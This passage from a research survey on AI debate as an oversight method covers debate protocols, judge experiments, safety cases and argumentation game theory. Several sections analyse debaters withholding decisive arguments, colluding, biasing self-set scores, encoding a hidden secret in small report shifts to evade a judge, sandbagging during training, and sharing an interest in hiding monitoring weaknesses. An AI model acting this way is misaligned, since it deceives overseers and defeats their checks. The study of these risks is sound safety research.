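*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again narrows the debate to one part of a larger argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and a bigger error earns her more.

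Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims that must all be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true and still give a zero per cent chance that all 100 are true. If Alice picks one at random, it will probably be true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. She has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, which she can't do for the same reason he couldn't find the flaw in her argument.

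But Bob could treat an honest argument the same way. The protocol therefore protects only *stable* arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires faults in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies are faulty, the conclusion always changes, although each of them is wrong with probability only 1/4, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims, ρ = 100.

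An honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims and has a stable argument will then win, meaning she earns at least a known minimum reward on average. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward down. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so it may reject true answers but doesn't reward false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which three new co-authors had traced to the original definition of stability.

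The result is weaker in practice because the guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen. Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. At *q* = 10, that factor is already about a billion. Bob's effort can fairly be called comparable to Alice's only when *q* is very small, but the protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than *q*.

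Li and colleagues remove the first of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they continue from that subclaim. After *d* steps, the judge checks the one claim that remains.

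Sensitivity is again measured by ρ. If Alice falsely says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, a single wrong paper could change the result, and Bob objects. When every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64, and about 300 runs would catch one 99 per cent of the time. Checking every final claim in a tree with 99 branches at each step would take almost a million judgments.

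The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the proof assumes that the judge is always right about the final claim. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true final claims, independently each time. Over 300 runs, an honest Alice would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once. Comparing the number of losses, instead of treating one loss as proof of dishonesty, would help, but loss rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 64 are so close that telling them apart would take many more runs.

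| Protocol | What Alice needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A complete written argument that a person could check | The honest side is favoured on every question, even against unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument whose subclaims she can answer | For each dishonest strategy, some Bob limits its average reward |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | A stable argument whose subclaims she can answer | Repeated runs catch a false answer to any question with high probability |

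The opponent may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge when the computation also relies on outside judgments.

### What an explicit graph would add

Writing out the whole argument as a tree doesn't solve the obfuscation problem. Barnes and Christiano did this for several dishonest physics arguments and found no easy way to locate the flaw without checking every node. At the early branches, they could not even tell which half of the tree contained it.

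Li and colleagues prove a more general limit. Their checker sees the complete tree, has honest help from Bob, can question Alice freely, and can put *m* of the final claims to a human. If every step of a sound argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any such checker there is a set of flaws that would overturn the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and 16 checks, that is at most 25 percentage points. The limit arises because a checker with few checks must leave most of the tree unchecked, and the flaws can be there. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and that the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. A checker who could predict where people would find errors might do better.

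A graph can still show how sensitive the conclusion is, which Bob has to work out in their protocol. This sensitivity depends heavily on the choice of semantics. Suppose a conclusion faces ten objections, and one reply defeats each of them. Under grounded semantics, the conclusion fails if any of the ten replies is false, so ρ = 10. Adding two more replies to each objection doesn't reduce ρ, because all three replies to the same objection might be false together.

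A gradual semantics can work more like a vote. If a claim starts at 0.5 and 99 papers, all with the same score below 1, each support or attack it, both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy score the claim above 0.5 exactly when supporters outnumber attackers. With 66 supporters, ρ is about 4. This makes a gradual semantics a good choice when the evidence consists of many similar items, such as published studies, but a bad one for handling a decisive objection, which should win even against 66 papers.

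### How well judges do

All these guarantees depend on the judge getting the final claim right, so experiments with real judges matter as much as the theorems. The most informative recent ones are in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges were 507 people without expertise in the subjects. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

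In one comparison condition, called *consultancy*, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. In another, judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic.

| What people saw | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6 | 58.4 |
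| One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Only the gain in the top row was statistically significant. That gain is encouraging, but those judges happened to start well below chance, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than that of people who had consulted an adviser, but with roughly 100 people per condition, that gap could be random variation. Even after a debate, people got about four in ten questions wrong.

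When the researchers grouped judges' answers and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among judges who had read debates on the same question, 75.0 per cent of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3 per cent of all answers. But only 27.6 per cent of answers met that threshold, so an overseer who relied on them would need another way to settle the rest.

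The results for AI judges were mixed. These are the figures for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Under that instruction, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its assigned belief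 may just be following the instruction.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably fix the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In similar panels that didn't need a consensus, judges who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

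These experiments tested knowledge of facts, not long chains of reasoning, so they reveal little about obfuscated arguments. Earlier work suggests that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text under discussion, and that the judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that without this information gap, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In 2026, a team led by Kenton turned from judging to training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits the team with the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

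Judge accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to say. The judge would score well as long as the system was usually honest, yet would provide no oversight. They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth:

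score difference = log(*p* when it argues for the true answer) − log(*p* when it argues for the false answer)

*p* is the probability the judge assigns to the answer the system defends. If a judge believes a truthful system with a probability of 0.8 and a lying one with 0.6, the difference in ln *p* is about 0.29. The credulous judge would score 0. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did best on a version of this measure, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone. The measure suits training better than accuracy because it reflects what a system would gain by lying.

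The judges in these two studies worked from ordinary text, so neither study tests whether an argument graph would have helped them. The nearest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who found that a language model given a finished graph reached worse verdicts than a formula did. A direct test would show some judges a debate transcript and others the same debate as a graph. It should include debates in which nobody challenges the decisive flaw, since a tidy graph could make judges more willing to accept an unchallenged step.

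### Which parts of a safety case argumentation could support

The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues shows what else debate needs. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. To show that the agent won't sabotage the research, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
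2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. The agent does not become much less accurate once it is in use.
4. The few errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

Formal argumentation is most relevant to the claim that playing the debate game well produces correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process, *M*, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every path. This is close to computing the grounded extension of the whole debate tree, which is infeasible in practice. For the claim to hold, debate must reach nearly the same result as *M*, small errors must not change that result, and *M* must usually be right.

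| What the safety case assumes | What formal argumentation could contribute |
|---|---|
| Small errors don't change the conclusion | A calculation of how sensitive each step is |
| Arguments don't change the meaning of a term partway through | A separate symbol for each meaning, if someone notices the change |
| Judges don't make large systematic errors | Critical questions as a checklist, though only experiments can measure the errors |
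| The agent isn't avoiding winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them | Nothing; this needs evidence about the training process |

Prover-estimator debate is particularly vulnerable to changes in what a term means. Alice could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a judge who sees only the final claim would miss the change. Cross-examination, in which Bob questions separate copies of Alice, guards against this, but the prover-estimator protocol doesn't include it.

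Buhl and colleagues draw the safety case as an argument graph of claims, arguments and evidence, and attach *defeaters*, which are reasons that a claim might fail. Some defeaters have no good answer yet, such as the possibility that training gets stuck before the agent learns to play well. Grounded semantics would reject the claims that these defeaters attack, which fits Buhl and colleagues' view that nobody can yet make the case strong. But they also leave the evidence for the stability claim blank and list no defeater against that claim, so a program that looked only for attacks would accept it. To avoid this, the graph would need a standing objection to every claim without evidence, like the bank's complaint that nothing documents the leave.

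## When debaters gain by withholding or misusing arguments

An objection that a claim is undocumented stands until someone produces the document, and whoever holds the document may prefer to withhold it. Suppose the employer sent its letter straight to the bank, and the applicant doesn't know it exists. If the bank's system withholds *d*, nothing in the graph attacks *c*, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *c*} and the refusal stands.

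### When full disclosure pays

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to Dung's frameworks and called the result *argumentation mechanism design*. In their model, each agent has a private set of arguments and chooses which to reveal, and all agents reveal at once. Under the rule they use, the accepted arguments are the grounded extension of everything revealed. The rule is *strategy-proof* if full disclosure is a dominant strategy for every agent, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. Li and colleagues expect training for AI debate to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than when it is only part of a weaker equilibrium.

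Whether disclosure pays depends on what the agents want. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, assume that each agent wants one *focal argument* accepted and cares about nothing else. Let *A* be an agent's arguments, *x* its focal argument and G the grounded extension. If agents can hide arguments but not invent them, the rule is strategy-proof exactly when the following holds for every agent, every subset *S* of *A*, and every set *B* that the others might reveal:

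if *x* is not in G(*A* ∪ *B*), then *x* is not in G((*A* ∖ *S*) ∪ *B*)

In other words, an agent can never save its focal argument by hiding arguments if full disclosure would defeat it. This mostly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, so Rahwan and colleagues also give a condition that one can check on the graph. Full disclosure is a dominant strategy if no chain with an odd number of attacks leads from any of an agent's own arguments to its focal argument.

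The proof adds an agent's arguments one at a time and shows that no addition can remove *x* from the grounded extension. Suppose *x* is accepted and the agent adds a new argument *n*. No odd chain runs from *n* to *x*, so *n* doesn't attack *x* directly, and *x* has the same attackers as before. Each attacker was already attacked by some argument *y* that entered the extension in an earlier round. Two more attacks would extend any odd chain from *n* to *y* into an odd chain from *n* to *x*, so no such chain exists. The same reasoning therefore applies to *y* and its defenders, back to the unattacked arguments, so all of them stay in the extension, as does *x*.

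The loan dispute does not meet the condition. The bank's system holds *a* and *d*, and its focal argument is *a*. Argument *d* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *a*. With full disclosure, the grounded extension is {*b*, *d*} and the bank loses, but it wins if it hides *d*. Rahwan and colleagues interpret such a chain as an agent contradicting itself, and here the bank's own file contradicts its reason for refusing the loan.

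An odd chain doesn't always make hiding an argument worthwhile. If the bank also has the argument *k*, that the leave lasted fourteen months and so counts as a break, then *k* defeats *b* and the refusal stands whether or not the bank reveals *d*.

Rahwan and Larson's original version assumed that agents want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, because they lose face when others refute them. Under that assumption, full disclosure is a dominant strategy if no odd chain connects any two of an agent's arguments. Suppose the bank has also cancelled the applicant's overdraft because of the break, and *b* attacks that decision too. Revealing *d* leaves the bank with only *d* accepted, while hiding it leaves two arguments accepted. The original four-argument dispute is a counterexample to Rahwan and Larson's claim that the no-odd-chain condition is also necessary. In that dispute,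 the bank gets one argument accepted whether it reveals or hides *d*, and full disclosure is never worse for it, whatever the others reveal.

If agents can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues further require that no argument an agent lacks indirectly defends that agent's focal argument. Few real disputes would meet this condition. The allegation that the letter is forged defends the refusal through a chain of four attacks, so a bank with no evidence of forgery would still gain by alleging it. Rahwan and Larson avoid the problem by assuming that an external verifier expels anyone caught making up arguments, though they consider hiding arguments "almost impossible to detect in practice".

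Sharing the evidence works better than trying to detect withheld arguments. Suppose the applicant's representative can also see the whole file, and so can present *d*. If either side reveals everything, the combined graph is complete, whatever the other side leaves out. The side that the complete graph favours can therefore always win by full disclosure. This is a good reason to give both systems in an AI debate the same documents. Sharing evidence only works, however, if someone can present the whole graph, nobody invents arguments, and at least one side knows the decisive argument and wants to use it.

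### Strategy when people take turns

In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) treat hiding arguments as a normal part of a dispute and observe that honesty is the best policy only in "very restrictive circumstances". In their game, two players take turns adding arguments to a shared pool. Each knows only the pool and their own arguments. Each move must leave the disputed claim with the status that the player making it wants, and a player who can't achieve this loses.

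Debaters can weaken their own case by saying too much. In one example, a murder suspect explains away an identity card found near the scene by saying someone stole it. Later he says he was at a certain facility at the time. Nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the card can't have been stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this argument until the suspect offered his alibi.

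A player therefore has to choose a set of arguments that works now without helping the other side later. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, proved that even finding a set that works for the current turn is NP-complete. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, compares this with the difficulty of cheating. Under grounded semantics, the results are:

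| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check who is ahead | polynomial time |
| Find a move that puts you ahead | NP-complete |
| Plan a game with your opponent so that a chosen player wins, without any needless arguments | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Plan a certain win after secretly learning your opponent's arguments | PSPACE-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ consists of the problems in Π₂ᵖ with their yes and no answers swapped, so it also involves one search nested inside another. Maher calls a game *resistant* to a form of cheating if the cheating is harder to compute than honest play.

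The loan dispute shows how collusion could work. Suppose the bank has bribed the applicant's representative. The bank argues *a*, and the representative replies with *b* but adds that the employer's paperwork is unreliable. The bank answers with *c*. The representative can now produce the letter, but the earlier remark defeats it, so the bank wins a dispute it should have lost.

An auditor can catch this trick with a rule against needless arguments. The remark about paperwork wasn't needed to defeat *a*, and Maher proves that a player never gains by making a move with unnecessary parts. The rule therefore doesn't disadvantage honest players, and the auditor can enforce it from the public record. But in another of Maher's games, a player has two legitimate replies, and a colluder can choose the one that leads to a loss. No rule can expose this without also hindering honest play. The auditor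 must also see a player's private arguments to know whether that player still had something to say.

### Does computational difficulty protect anyone?

Maher relies on computational difficulty to discourage the collusion that audits miss, but this is weak protection against capable AI systems. The hardness results concern the hardest cases, which Governatori and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect practice. A player with 20 private arguments has only about a million possible moves, and a computer can evaluate them all. The results of the 2025 solver competition suggest that larger graphs may also be solvable.

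A dishonest debater also doesn't need a perfect plan. The bank gains by hiding one letter, which takes no search. Honest play is also hard in the worst case, so the difficulty may hurt an applicant with little computing power more than a bank with a lot of it.

Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, as did OpenAI's work. Maher's results assume instead that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy containing NP and Σ₂ᵖ are distinct. But an overseer shouldn't depend on either kind of assumption when the disputes are small enough to search.

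### Honest arguments with a second purpose

A debater can misuse arguments without hiding the decisive one or saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several sets of true evidence would each win the debate, so the debater picks one that points towards poor maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about the cause of the damage, which neither side debated.

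In their model, a debater has a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ, such as conveying a particular piece of information. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the importance of the latent objective, while keeping its performance on the task above a set level.

They apply the model to the version of doubly-efficient debate designed for uncertain judgments. Alice goes through a computation of *T* steps and reports the probability of a "yes" at each one. The protocol then draws an answer with that probability. Bob makes his own estimates and challenges a report too far from them. Suppose Alice has a yes-or-no secret, and she raises every report by a small amount Δ if the secret is "yes" and lowers it by Δ if it is "no".

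If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150 times the sensitivity *K* from the original protocol, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation answers "yes". Although each shift is too small to challenge, the information about the secret in the judge's record grows over many steps, at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the record reveals a fixed share of the secret.

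The result is a proof of concept, and the attack is slow. With *K* = 1, the largest safe shift is 1/2400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. No human judge would read that much, let alone notice the pattern. The proof concerns what the record contains, not what a judge would come to believe, and Holland and colleagues did not test language models. A debater using ordinary language has much more freedom to choose examples, emphasis and order, so the bridge example is probably the more realistic danger.

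The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad report. He can detect shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*) by comparing the average over the last *W* steps with the correct values. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch shifts that the original test missed. In the analysis, an Alice who doesn't shift her reports still wins a sound case at least 60 per cent of the time, while one who shifts them detectably wins at most 0.7 per cent of the time. However, the judge has to do more work, and the check can detect drift in only one direction. An Alice who raised some reports and lowered others according to a code could keep the average shift close to zero.

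A correct verdict therefore supports only the claim under debate. If the city wants to sue the maintenance company, it needs a separate debate about maintenance, where someone has a reason to present the evidence that the first debater left out. Reusing old transcripts for other questions has the same problem, because the statements in them can all be true and still be a misleading sample of the evidence.

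### Shared blind spots and common interests

Rewarding one debater for refuting the other does not help when both miss an objection, which is more likely if they are copies of the same model. Suppose each debater has a 20 per cent chance of missing a decisive objection. If they miss things independently, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same things, both will miss it 20 per cent of the time, as often as one debater would alone. Models from different companies may also share training data, so using them does not guarantee independence.

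Debaters with opposite goals in the debate can still have a common interest outside it. For example, two systems might both prefer that the judge not learn about a weakness in how people monitor them. If mentioning the weakness would win the debate, whether a debater does so depends on whether the reward for winning outweighs that shared interest. If the weakness is irrelevant to the question, neither debater has any reason to bring it up.

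### When the debater sets the scores

In a quantitative graph, a model that both argues and sets the base scores can influence the result without hiding or inventing anything. In the repayment example, DF-QuAD gave the claim a strength of 0.492, just below the threshold. If the model scores the missed card payments at 0.75 instead of 0.8, the claim's strength rises to 0.517 and the bank grants the loan. Few reviewers would object to such a small change. Changing edge weights alone can move this claim's strength across most of the range from 0 to 1, and a model that can also change base scores has even more influence over the result.

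A model can do any of this without intending to. If it finds its own arguments convincing, it will tend to score them highly, and the mistake that led it to write a bad argument may also lead it to overrate that argument.

### How well the remedies work

*Independent scorers* remove the most direct conflict of interest, and some indirect evidence supports them. In Han and colleagues' debate system, accuracy rose by about three points when a separate decision model supplied the claim's starting score. But that model may simply have been better at the task, and no debater was trying to exploit it. Pavlíček and colleagues' auditor is a good design to copy because it doesn't know which side an argument is meant to help, so it can't favour that side. Even a perfect scorer can only rate the arguments it receives, though, so it can't make up for a blind spot the debaters share.

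*Human-added arguments* could fill such gaps when the person knows something that the models don't. An applicant, for example, knows when her child was born and whom to ask for a letter. The evidence that people will spot a missing argument in unfamiliar material is much weaker. People in the house-price experiment did not make up for evidence the system had missed, and ArgEval's own researchers made its successful corrections. For now, this remedy has the most support where people are contesting decisions about their own lives.

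Penalties for refuted claims have theoretical support, but only when the judge can check the claims. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), one economist argues that a higher minimum wage helps productivity and another argues that it harms it. A politician asks each for four historical examples and checks all eight, and an economist who submits a false one loses immediately. This deters the economists from inventing examples, but it doesn't settle the debate, because both sides have at least four genuine ones.

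The politician can go further by randomly ranking all possible sets of four examples in advance and favouring whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Suppose one side has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8. The first can form 35,960 sets and the second only 70, so the first wins about 99.8 per cent of the time. But the better-supported side isn't always the one with more arguments, since a single genuine letter can be decisive. Designing a good rule is also hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

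Debaters should be penalised for statements they knew, or could easily have found out, were false, rather than for every argument that loses. Suppose a debater gains one point if an objection stands and loses one if the other side refutes it. An objection with a 30 per cent chance of standing is worth −0.4 points on average, so the debater withholds it, although an overseer might badly want to hear it. The complaint that nothing documents the leave was reasonable until the letter appeared, and a penalty would discourage the bank's reviewer from asking for evidence next time.
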